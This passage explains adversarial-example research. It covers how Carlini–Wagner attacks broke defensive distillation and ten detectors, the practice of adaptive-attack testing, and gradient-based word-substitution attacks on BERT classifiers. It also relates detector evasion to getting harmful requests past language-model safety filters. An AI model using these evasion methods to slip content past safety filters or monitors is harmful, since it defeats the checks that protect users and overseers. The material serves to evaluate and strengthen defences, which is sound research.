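A month before the full attack appeared, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a few changes to JSMA were enough to break defensive distillation. They divided the logits by the temperature T, took gradients of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of attempts against an ordinary network, though the comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for the distilled one.

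The full attacks, which use the margin loss, succeeded on every image. These are the average changes for random targets:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That seems slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation increased the L2 and L∞ changes needed for a successful attack by about 80%. Still, an L∞ change of 0.023 is only about six steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is hard to see.

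Raising the distillation temperature made JSMA fail more often without making the network any harder to fool, which is better evidence that the defence didn't work as its designers thought. In the original tests, JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to about 25% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same fall when they reran JSMA, but the distance to the nearest adversarial example that their L2 attack could find had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

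### Gradient masking and the transfer test

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, which may be too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a defender can cause this without intending or knowing it. Masking can distort even measures of robustness that don't rely on attacks, such as CLEVER, a score meant to give a lower limit on the change needed to fool a network.

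Carlini and Wagner's second test of distillation doesn't use the defended network's gradients, so masking them doesn't prevent the attack. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and checked whether these also fooled the distilled one. An example that only just crosses the first network's decision boundary may well not cross the second's, so they raised the confidence parameter κ to push the examples further across. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, the success rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about 20. Against the distilled network, the rate reached 100% at a κ of 40. They argue that any effective defence must stop such transfer, since otherwise an attacker can make the examples on a model that is easier to attack.

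The transfer test can also help to tell masking from real robustness. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, one network was trained on digits whose pixels had been changed by up to 0.15. When the attack changed pixels by 0.3, direct attacks on this network succeeded 10% of the time, but examples made on a surrogate succeeded 39% of the time. The surrogate's gradients were evidently a better guide to the network's weaknesses than the network's own gradients. For a network trained with changes of 0.3, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%, so the low figure for direct attacks was much more believable.

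Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped design defensive distillation, accepted the result. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they wrote that the defence "can now be evaded" and attributed this to masking and transfer. Their revised version kept the temperature at 1 and gave the student an extra class for inputs on which the teacher's predictions were uncertain. On MNIST, direct and transferred attacks were about equally successful against it, which they took as a sign that masking was no longer the main problem. They called the evaluation preliminary, and some examples made with a Carlini–Wagner-type attack still evaded the revised defence.

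### Ten detectors

Since nobody could make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, many researchers tried to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers. A detector beside a classifier is set up like a safety filter beside a language model. Either can block an input, so the attacker has to get past it and still get the desired output from the main model. However, a detector looks for signs of tampering, while a safety filter looks for harmful content.

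An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the objective as one more term:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (f(x + δ) + g(x + δ))

Here f is the classifier's margin loss, and g is positive when the detector would flag the image and zero when it wouldn't. One of the ten detectors, for example, estimates how typical an image is by comparing the values in the network's last hidden layer with those for training images of the same class. Carlini and Wagner set g to reach zero when the altered image looked more typical than half of the training images. They ran the attack in two stages so that each could have its own c. The first stage fooled the classifier, and the second continued from that solution until the detector accepted the image.

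For detectors that are themselves neural networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the detector and the original classifier into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". This class's logit is (D + 1) times the highest ordinary logit, where D is the detector's own logit and is positive when it flags an input. If the highest ordinary logit is 8, a D of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so the input is classified as adversarial, while a D of −0.25 gives it 6, so the ordinary class is chosen. The ordinary L2 attack can then run on the merged classifier unchanged, because the margin loss already requires the target's logit to exceed that of every other class. They chose this formula because it is mostly linear, so a single c can work throughout the search.

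None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. Five did not increase robustness, three increased it slightly, and two helped only on simple data. The table shows the average L2 change for some of them.

| Detector | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
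| Detector network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Typicality of the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first two detectors each caught about 98% of Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger. Hiding the detector's weights didn't help much. Carlini and Wagner attacked their own copy of the first detector, trained on separate data, and 98% of the resulting examples also fooled the original.

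Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. The detector that reads inner layers caught 99% of examples from older, simpler attacks but 81% of Carlini–Wagner examples, while wrongly flagging 28% of ordinary images. Another detector relied on a statistical difference that came from a quirk of MNIST. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attack had been changing them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and the difference did not appear on CIFAR-10.

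The dropout detector was the only one that Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken". It runs the network many times, switching off random neurons each time, and flags the input if the outputs vary too much. Their first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good defence. The problem was again that the detector measures variation in probabilities rather than logits, so no single value of c worked. They then dropped the detector's score from the objective and added up the margin losses of many copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off. An image that fools all the copies produces consistent outputs, so the detector does not flag it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than without the detector,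 though they were still invisible.

Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst. This did not surprise Carlini and Wagner, since inputs that can fool one network can presumably fool a second. Safety filters, nearly all of which are neural networks, may be vulnerable for the same reason, although attackers can't make the tiny changes to text that these attacks made to pixels.

### Testing with adaptive attacks

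Carlini and Wagner concluded from these cases that researchers should test a defence with an attack designed for it and, if the attack fails, find out why before trusting the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define such an "adaptive" attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows the defence and is limited only by the stated assumptions about access and the size of the change to the input. If the defender then alters the defence, the test has to start again. They also point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of security, but no number of failed attacks can prove it.

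Athalye and colleagues applied the rule to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This conversion has no useful gradient, so the team ran it normally but used a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The defence's designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack, and the new attack reduced this to zero under the same limit on changes to the image. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack covering the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging the gradient over a random sample of these choices.

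Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masking:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate, or allowing unlimited changes doesn't bring it to 100%.

The two defences that didn't rely on masking both trained the network on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy claimed for either, although the stronger one classified only 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

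Researchers took up the rule quickly. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In that paper, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests, and brought the accuracy of every one well below what its designers had claimed. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Some tests also used a loss that didn't track the attack's success, so even optimising it perfectly could have missed an adversarial example. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive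 testing can't be automated. The problem has since recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues overcame twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

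## Moving the attack from pixels to words

Carlini and Wagner's attack relies on two properties of images. A pixel can take almost any value, so the optimiser's output is very nearly a valid image, and images separated by a small L2 distance usually look the same to a person. Text has neither property. A slightly changed embedding seldom matches any word, and replacing it with a real word's embedding can undo the attack. Even if the replacement works, no simple distance measures whether the new sentence still means the same thing.

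### Rounding to a real word

Rounding moves a pixel by at most about 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but it can move a word's embedding much farther. Suppose a classifier labels one-word reviews, and three words each have an embedding of two numbers. The classifier labels a review negative if the first number is below 0.6 and positive otherwise, so it labels "mediocre" positive.

| Word | Embedding | Classifier's label |
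|---|---|---|
| awful | (0, 0) | negative |
| dreadful | (0.4, 0.9) | negative |
| mediocre | (1.5, 0.2) | positive |

The review is "awful", and the attacker wants the label "positive". The smallest change that works moves the embedding to (0.6, 0), on the decision boundary. No word has that embedding, so the attacker rounds to the nearest one. "Awful" is 0.6 away and the other two words are both about 0.92 away, so rounding restores the original review and the attack fails.

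A higher confidence parameter κ can get round this. Suppose the gap between the two logits changes by 5 for each unit of the first number. With a κ of 1, the attack has to continue to (0.8, 0), where "positive" leads by one logit. "Mediocre" is now the nearest word, at a distance of 0.73 against 0.80 for "awful", so rounding to it moves the text further onto the positive side. This fools the classifier but turns a damning review into a lukewarm one. The true synonym, "dreadful", doesn't help the attacker because the classifier labels it correctly. To keep the meaning, the attacker would have to change another word, and this review doesn't have one that would work.

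Longer texts offer more words to change, but minimizing the L2 distance tends to spread small changes over many of them. This is because L2 squares each change, which penalizes one large change more than several small ones. Rounding then cancels the small changes. Carlini and Wagner could repair a rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time, but the smallest repair to a sentence made of whole-word tokens is to replace a word.

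Researchers met the same problem when they trained text classifiers on altered embeddings to make them more robust. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that the altered embeddings typically don't match any word in the dictionary, which makes it hard to tell what the adversary has done. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) offered an early remedy, allowing only directions that point from the original word towards other real words. In the example, "awful" could move towards "dreadful", towards "mediocre" or in a weighted mixture of the two directions. The weights show which substitutions would hurt the classifier most. A mixture can still end up between words, so an attacker who needs actual text has to round to a real word.

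In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested three attacks adapted from images, which change the word embeddings and then round each one to the nearest word. They used BLEU, a score for shared words and phrases that gives 100 to identical texts, to measure how much of the original wording survived. On short Yelp reviews, a version of the fast gradient method lowered one classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 88.7%, but the altered reviews had a BLEU score of only 15.4. TextFooler, which replaces one influential word at a time with a similar word, lowered accuracy slightly further, to 86.5%, with a BLEU score of 92.6. The paper calls the output of the gradient-based attacks "word salad". Rounding at the end can therefore produce successful attacks, but it destroys most of the text.

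### Distance and meaning

The image distances have counterparts in text. The L0 distance becomes the number of changed words, and an attacker can compute the L2 distance between two lists of embeddings. But adding "not" to a review changes only one word and can reverse the reviewer's verdict. Embedding distance is also unreliable, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings.

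If an altered image stays close to the original, its correct label is more or less guaranteed to stay the same. The attacker has to check this separately for text. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker could otherwise trivially change a sentiment classifier's answer by replacing "amazing" with "awful", even though the new answer would be correct.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible requirements for an altered text into four kinds. The text may have to keep the original meaning, add no grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original, or arouse no suspicion in a reader. In the paper's example, a line of Shakespeare, changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks only the requirement on meaning. Changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious, because Shakespeare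 never used "gonna".

An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label if the classifier's task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. What an attack must preserve therefore depends on the task.

### SemAttack

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, deal with rounding by doing it at every step, and with meaning by limiting which words the attack may choose. Before the search begins, SemAttack makes a list of allowed substitutes for each token. It then looks for a change e* to the embeddings that minimises

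‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

Here x′ is the altered text, c is the trade-off constant and g is the margin loss, with a floor at −κ. For an untargeted attack, g is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit.

In each round, the optimiser first moves the embeddings a short way in the direction that lowers this total. For each token, SemAttack then picks the word from the allowed list whose embedding is closest to the moved one. Most tokens stay the same, but the changes to the embeddings accumulate across rounds, so a word that does not switch in one round may switch later. The attack runs for at most 100 rounds, and the final text needs no rounding because it already consists of real tokens.

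The published algorithm chooses the closest words before it computes the margin loss, and that choice has no useful gradient. The program therefore presumably computes the gradient at the chosen words and applies it to the embeddings as if the choice had not happened. Athalye and colleagues used a similar approximation against the image defence that turned pixels into rows of ones and zeros.

In the example above, a list containing only "awful" and "dreadful" would stop the attack from choosing "mediocre". At (0.8, 0), "awful" would still be closer than "dreadful", so the word would not change. The meaning would be safe, but only because someone had drawn up a good list. Wang and colleagues build theirs from three sources:

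- **Typos.** The list contains misspellings that a person can still read, about five per word. For Chinese, it contains characters that look or sound like the original.
- **WordNet synonyms.** WordNet is a hand-made database that groups English words by meaning. SemAttack keeps only synonyms with the most common part of speech, which leaves about 2.4 per word. It excludes broader terms, which could replace "fifth" with "rank".
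- **BERT neighbours.** BERT is a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. The list contains words whose vectors are often close to the original word's vector in that context, about 4.5 per word.

To build the BERT list, the team ran up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 words through BERT and stored about 2.2 million vectors. To find substitutes, SemAttack looks up the 700 vectors nearest to that of the word in its sentence and keeps any word that appears more than eight times among them. This separates different senses of a word. The neighbours of "experienced" include "encountered" and "saw" when it is a verb, and "skilled" and "trained" when it is an adjective. In a one-star review that mentioned experienced sales staff, changing only "experienced" to "skilled" made a BERT classifier predict five stars.

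The main test used a BERT classifier that rated Yelp reviews from one to five stars. The reviews averaged 135 words, and the classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 70.6%. SemAttack's untargeted attack reduced this to 2.4% by changing 4.3% of the words, or about six in an average review. Any wrong rating counted as a success, even three stars instead of two. The targeted attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the most opposite rating, which was five stars for a bad review and one star for most others. It succeeded 93.8% of the time but changed 10.2% of the words.

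| Allowed substitutes | Untargeted success | Words changed | Targeted success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 42.4% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| WordNet synonyms | 84.6% | 6.7% | 69.3% | 13.9% |
| BERT neighbours | 91.3% | 4.7% | 79.7% | 11.1% |
| All three | 97.6% | 4.3% | 93.8% | 10.2% |
| Any word (HotFlip) | 71.5% | 14.9% | 24.0% | 44.9% |

The last row shows an earlier attack, HotFlip, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in any word from the vocabulary. HotFlip had far more words to choose from than SemAttack, yet it did worse and changed more of the text. Restricting SemAttack to its lists evidently did little harm, and searching over the whole text at once probably also helped it.

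Shorter texts were harder to attack with few changes. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, SemAttack changed only the second sentence, which averaged seven words. Untargeted attacks succeeded 92.6% of the time and changed 15.6% of the words, while targeted attacks succeeded 72.6% of the time and changed 20.0%. On Chinese news headlines, the untargeted attack succeeded 99% of the time and changed about two characters per headline.

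Wang and colleagues also asked people to classify 50 unaltered Yelp texts and 50 altered by the targeted attack. People were right 95.6% of the time on the unaltered texts and 93.9% on the altered ones. The gap means little with so few texts, and the altered texts clearly did not confuse people the way they confused BERT.

People had an easier task than BERT, however, because they chose only between the correct label and the attacker's, which was often at the other end of the scale. Someone who reads "mediocre" in place of "awful" will still choose one star over five. The test can therefore rule out changes that reverse a review's meaning, but not changes that soften it by a star or two. This matters more for the untargeted attack, which may need to shift the rating by only one star, and the new rating may be correct for the reworded review. In the targeted attack, a review softened from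 one star to two should still not get five.

### T3

Before leading the work on SemAttack, Boxin Wang tried a different approach in *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019), which adds a new sentence to the text and leaves the original words unchanged. The meaning of a review, for example, should therefore survive unless the added sentence contradicts it. *T3* searches for this sentence with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns text into vectors and back again.

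T3's autoencoder follows the grammar of the sentence. A parser first arranges the words in a tree, usually with the main verb at the top and the words that depend on it below. The encoder works up the tree, combining the vectors of lower words into those above them, until the vector at the root represents the whole sentence. The decoder works down the same tree, choosing each word based on the word above it, that word's vector, and the grammatical relation between the two words. Because the tree stays the same, the new sentence should have roughly the same structure as the old one.

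For a review, the attack starts with a "seed", such as a sentence copied from the review itself. The encoder turns this into a latent vector z, an internal representation that the decoder can turn back into text. T3 then searches for a change z* that minimises

‖z*‖ + c · f(z + z*)

Here f is again the margin loss. The decoder turns z + z* into a sentence, and f is computed from the classifier's output on that sentence followed by the original review. This is Carlini and Wagner's objective with a decoder placed between the variable and the classifier. Keeping the change small now limits how far the added sentence moves from the seed, rather than how far the review moves from the original.

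A decoder normally picks the word with the highest score at each position. Like rounding, this choice jumps from one word to another and has no useful gradient. During the search, T3 therefore uses a softmax, which gives the classifier a weighted blend of words. It gradually lowers the softmax's temperature, the same number that defensive distillation raised. At a temperature of 1, two words with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.1, the first word gets more than 0.9999. The blend is smooth enough for gradient descent at the start and nearly a single word by the end, so switching to the highest-scoring word then changes little. Lowering the temperature too soon would make the gradient tiny almost everywhere.

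T3 has a word-level version, which changes the vectors of the individual words, and a sentence-level version, which changes only the vector at the root. In one successful example, the seed sentence was about expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around a restaurant. T3 replaced "donkeys" with a second "chickens", and the classifier changed its rating of a very negative review to the most positive rating.

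Against a BERT classifier on Yelp, the word-level version of T3 reached 99.0% targeted success. Seq2Sick, an earlier attack that Wang and colleagues adapted to edit the same added sentence, reached 97.4%, so the tree added little to the success rate in this test. The tree was meant to keep the sentence grammatical. When people compared sentences from the two versions of T3, the sentence-level version won 65.67% of the votes for quality. It was also much less effective. BERT classified 36.3% of reviews correctly after the sentence-level attack, compared with 0.7% after the word-level attack. The sentence-level version gives the optimiser less freedom because it uses a single vector at the root instead of one for every word.

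The autoencoder mattered more in tests on question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. One such model gave exactly the right answer 60.0% of the time. The word-level version reduced this to 15.0% and the sentence-level version to 29.3%, but an ordinary autoencoder that processed words in sequence reduced it only to 51.3%. That autoencoder was also worse at reproducing sentences from their vectors. If an unchanged vector doesn't return the original sentence, the optimiser has poor information about how changing the vector will change the words.

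Question answering also required a different margin loss. The model uses separate sets of logits to choose where in the passage its answer starts and ends. T3 adds together the margin losses for these two positions, so the attack succeeds only if both of the attacker's positions have the highest logits. It put a false answer chosen in advance into the added sentence, and BERT gave exactly that answer 43.4% of the time. The starting sentence had a large effect on a related attack that didn't fix the answer in advance. With the same number of steps, BERT's exact-match score fell from 81.2 to 67.9 when the starting sentence was random, but to 29.3 when T3 built it from the question.

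People did worse on the altered texts too. Their accuracy at judging the sentiment of reviews fell from 0.95 to 0.82 with either version of T3. In question answering, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 91.0 to 81.8 for the sentence-level version and 82.9 for the word-level one. Wang and colleagues say that human performance was "barely affected", which seems too generous for a drop of 13 points. They attribute part of the loss in question answering to ties between annotators, which they had broken at random. Breaking the ties in favour of the correct answer raised the word-level score to 89.2. They don't report the same calculation for sentiment, but suggest that longer texts may have made both tasks harder.

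An attack can therefore change a reader's judgement even if it leaves the original words in place. If an added sentence makes someone see a bad review as a good one, the text is not an adversarial example for that reader. Human accuracy fell far less than BERT's, however, so most of T3's successes probably do show a fault in the classifier. Many examples from T3 and SemAttack also fooled classifiers that the attacks had not been built for.

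### Measuring whether a text attack is valid

The simplest measure is the share of words changed, which SemAttack reports as 4.3% for its untargeted attack on Yelp. It is exact and easy to compare, but it gives the same score to swapping in a harmless synonym as to swapping in a word that reverses the review's verdict. BLEU has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues found that HotFlip scored well on BLEU for short Yelp reviews, but human judges considered its output a poor paraphrase.

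Similarity scores are meant to compare meanings instead of words. A common method uses a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn each text into a vector, then computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. Many attacks discard any change that scores below a threshold, often about 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this check by replacing up to ten words in news texts with different kinds of substitute. Antonyms gave almost the same scores as synonyms. Even common words chosen at random generally kept the similarity above about 0.80. The encoder gives similar vectors to texts that share most of their words, even if the remaining words change the meaning.

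A similarity model is also a neural network, so an attack can exploit its errors as well as the classifier's. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) attacked two such models directly by replacing at least three words in a text with antonyms and searching for cases where the similarity score stayed high. If a text attack relies on one of these errors, the classifier's changed answer may be correct, and the error is in the similarity model.

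Morris then compared how many of these false matches and how many ordinary attacks on classifiers each model allowed over a range of thresholds. On a scale where 1 is best, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 in nine tests. BERTScore, which compares the two texts' token vectors, scored between 0.29 and 0.59 and was lower every time. This weakens one piece of evidence for SemAttack, an average BERTScore of 0.91 on Yelp. But at any threshold, ordinary attacks were more than twice as common as antonym attacks, so Morris thinks most published examples may well be real errors by the classifier.

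Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and a lower figure usually means more fluent writing. SemAttack's altered reviews had a perplexity of 34.4, compared with 57.1 for HotFlip's. A typo that any reader would understand raises perplexity, but the measure can't detect when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. Other automatic measures of fluency can fail more badly. Xu and colleagues tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, and it rated some of the incoherent text as highly acceptable.

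Grammar checkers also miss errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the widely used checker LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors. An attack that uses such a checker as a filter may end up producing errors that the checker misses. Chiang and Lee found this in one attack, whose substitutions were often wrong forms of the original verb.

This leaves human ratings, which depend heavily on the question people are asked. Morris and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't ask whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ. They suggest asking people to rate their agreement that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and requiring an average of at least 4. In the SemAttack study, people instead rated language quality, giving SemAttack 3.52 out of 5 and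 the three other attacks between 3.34 and 3.51. Those gaps are tiny compared with the spread of the ratings, and it is hard to tell how good 3.52 is without a rating for the original reviews.

### How many published attacks change the meaning

When Morris and colleagues asked people their stricter question, the two leading attacks they tested both scored well below 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and a genetic attack, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising versions of a text, averaged 2.70. Of the changes the two attacks made, 38% added grammatical errors, including some that people rarely make, such as "we wanting". People shown a mixture of real film reviews and ones altered by TextFooler told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

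They then rebuilt TextFooler with stricter limits. They asked people how similar two words or sentences had to be before most would say they meant the same thing, and raised the similarity thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also rejected any change that LanguageTool flagged. Ratings for meaning rose to about 4, but the attack rarely worked.

| Data | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning, original limits | Meaning, stricter limits |
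|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success. Removing it raised success on Yelp back to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. TextFooler's reported success rate had been higher than the genetic attack's because TextFooler accepted worse substitutes. Under the same limits, the genetic attack succeeded slightly more often, although it needed over 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

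These results show that most of the original success rate depended on changes that people don't accept as preserving the meaning. A better attack might still find valid adversarial examples for some of the 95% of Yelp reviews where TextFooler failed under the stricter limits. TextFooler's search is greedy and doesn't use gradients, and Morris and colleagues didn't try an optimisation attack under those limits. A threshold of 0.98 may also reject many good substitutes, because similarity scores are poor at separating synonyms from other words.

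Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different attacks. Every method they tested succeeded partly by changing the text's original sentiment, and they write that the methods in a way "cheat". They judged TextFooler more favorably, as it did best overall in their human tests, but they compared attacks at much lower success rates. Text quality generally fell as the required success rate rose.

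One cause is that the lists of substitutes mix different senses of a word. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. They found that 20.2% matched the sense used in the original text, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but WordNet also lists "urge", from the sense of pushing for something. SemAttack's filter wouldn't remove "urge", because it checks the part of speech, and "recommend" and "urge" are both verbs.

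Lists generated by BERT contained even fewer synonyms. When Chiang and Lee hid a word and took BERT's 30 best guesses, an average of 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense, and some were antonyms. This probably overstates the problem, because they counted a word as a synonym only if WordNet listed it and didn't ask people to judge the rest, so they may have rejected some good substitutes. SemAttack also uses BERT differently. It compares vectors of words in context, and its lists are much shorter. Still, words that occur in the same contexts need not mean the same thing, and the SemAttack study contains no human test of the individual substitutions.

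How much these criticisms matter depends on what the attacker needs. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a pirated PDF to get it past a filter. The people who download it know about the alterations and don't mind them as long as they can still read the content. Someone trying to get a harmful request past a safety filter is in a similar position, so success rates under the strictest limits may make a filter look safer than it is. A change of meaning still matters, because if the substitutions make a harmful request harmless, the filter is right to let it through and the attacker gains nothing.

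## Searching over tokens directly

SemAttack and T3 optimise vectors and then have to turn them back into words. Two other attacks avoid this step. GBDA (2021) optimises the probability of every possible token at every position, so the attacker can sample text directly from the result. HotFlip (2017) works on real text throughout and uses the gradient only to choose which token to replace and what to replace it with.

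### Optimising probabilities instead of embeddings

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack). The attack keeps a table of scores, Θ, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities. The original token at each position starts with a score of 12 or 15, and all other tokens start at 0. In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84%, and 15 gives it 99%, so the search starts close to the original text.

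GBDA then looks for scores that make randomly drawn text fool the classifier. A random draw has no useful gradient, so during the search GBDA replaces it with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ) / T)

Here π̃ᵢⱼ is the weight of token j at position i, T is the temperature, and each g is a fresh random number from the bell-like Gumbel distribution. The classifier receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by π̃. Without the noise, the weights would be the softmax that T3 uses.

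Suppose a position has only two possible words, "awful" with a score of 2 and "dreadful" with a score of 1. Their softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the Gumbel noise adds 0.1 to "awful" and 1.5 to "dreadful", the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so "dreadful" leads. At a temperature of 1, the classifier gets a blend that is 60% "dreadful". At 0.1, the blend is 98% "dreadful", which is almost a real word. Over many draws, "dreadful" leads 27% of the time, because with Gumbel noise each token's chance of having the highest total equals its softmax probability. A blend at low temperature therefore behaves much like a real draw, but it changes smoothly when the scores change.

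At each step GBDA draws ten blended texts and uses Adam to lower their average value of

max(z_y − max over k≠y of z_k + κ, 0) + λ₁ · (lack of fluency) + λ₂ · (loss of meaning)

where z_y is the logit of the correct label y. The first term is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss for an untargeted attack. They put the floor at −κ, whereas GBDA adds κ and puts the floor at 0, which only shifts the loss by a constant. Guo and colleagues chose κ from 3, 5 and 10, so they always demanded a clear lead. The lead probably helps because the final text is a random draw, which may do worse than the blends the optimiser saw.

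Two penalties replace the squared distance. The fluency penalty is the text's negative log-likelihood under a language model, which grows as the tokens become harder to predict. The language model has to use the same tokens as the classifier, so the team trained one for BERT. The penalty for lost meaning is 1 minus the BERTScore, which here matches each original token with the most similar token in the new text and gives rarer words more weight. Both penalties have gradients, so they can guide the search, while a similarity threshold can only reject a finished candidate. The constant λ₂ replaces the trade-off constant c, but it weights the change to the text instead of the margin loss. The team set λ₂ using separate data instead of searching for a new value for each text.

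After 100 steps, GBDA draws whole texts from the final probabilities, up to 100 times, until one fools the classifier. The draws consist of real tokens, so they need no rounding, but they can change slightly when converted to ordinary text and back. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and the reported accuracies account for it.

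### What GBDA achieved

On AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, GBDA reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5%. In the text of an earlier preprint, Guo and colleagues reported a drop from 94.2% to 2.5%, although its results table also listed the starting accuracy as 95.1%. GBDA reduced accuracy to below 10% on nearly all the other tasks and models they tried.

BERT-Attack, which gets replacement words from BERT and tests them by querying the classifier, reduced accuracy on AG News to 10.6%. It uses only the classifier's scores, while GBDA uses the classifier's weights. In a fairer comparison, GBDA optimised the token probabilities on a GPT-2 classifier, then tested up to 1,000 samples for each text on a BERT classifier, using only the labels it returned.

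| Attack on BERT, AG News | Needs from BERT | Accuracy left | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Weights | 3.5% | – | 0.80 |
| GBDA, optimised on GPT-2 | Labels | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | Scores | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| BAE (also uses BERT's suggestions) | Scores | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |

GBDA still did best, though by a much smaller margin. Its query count leaves out the work on GPT-2, which uses the attacker's computing time but requires no queries to the target.

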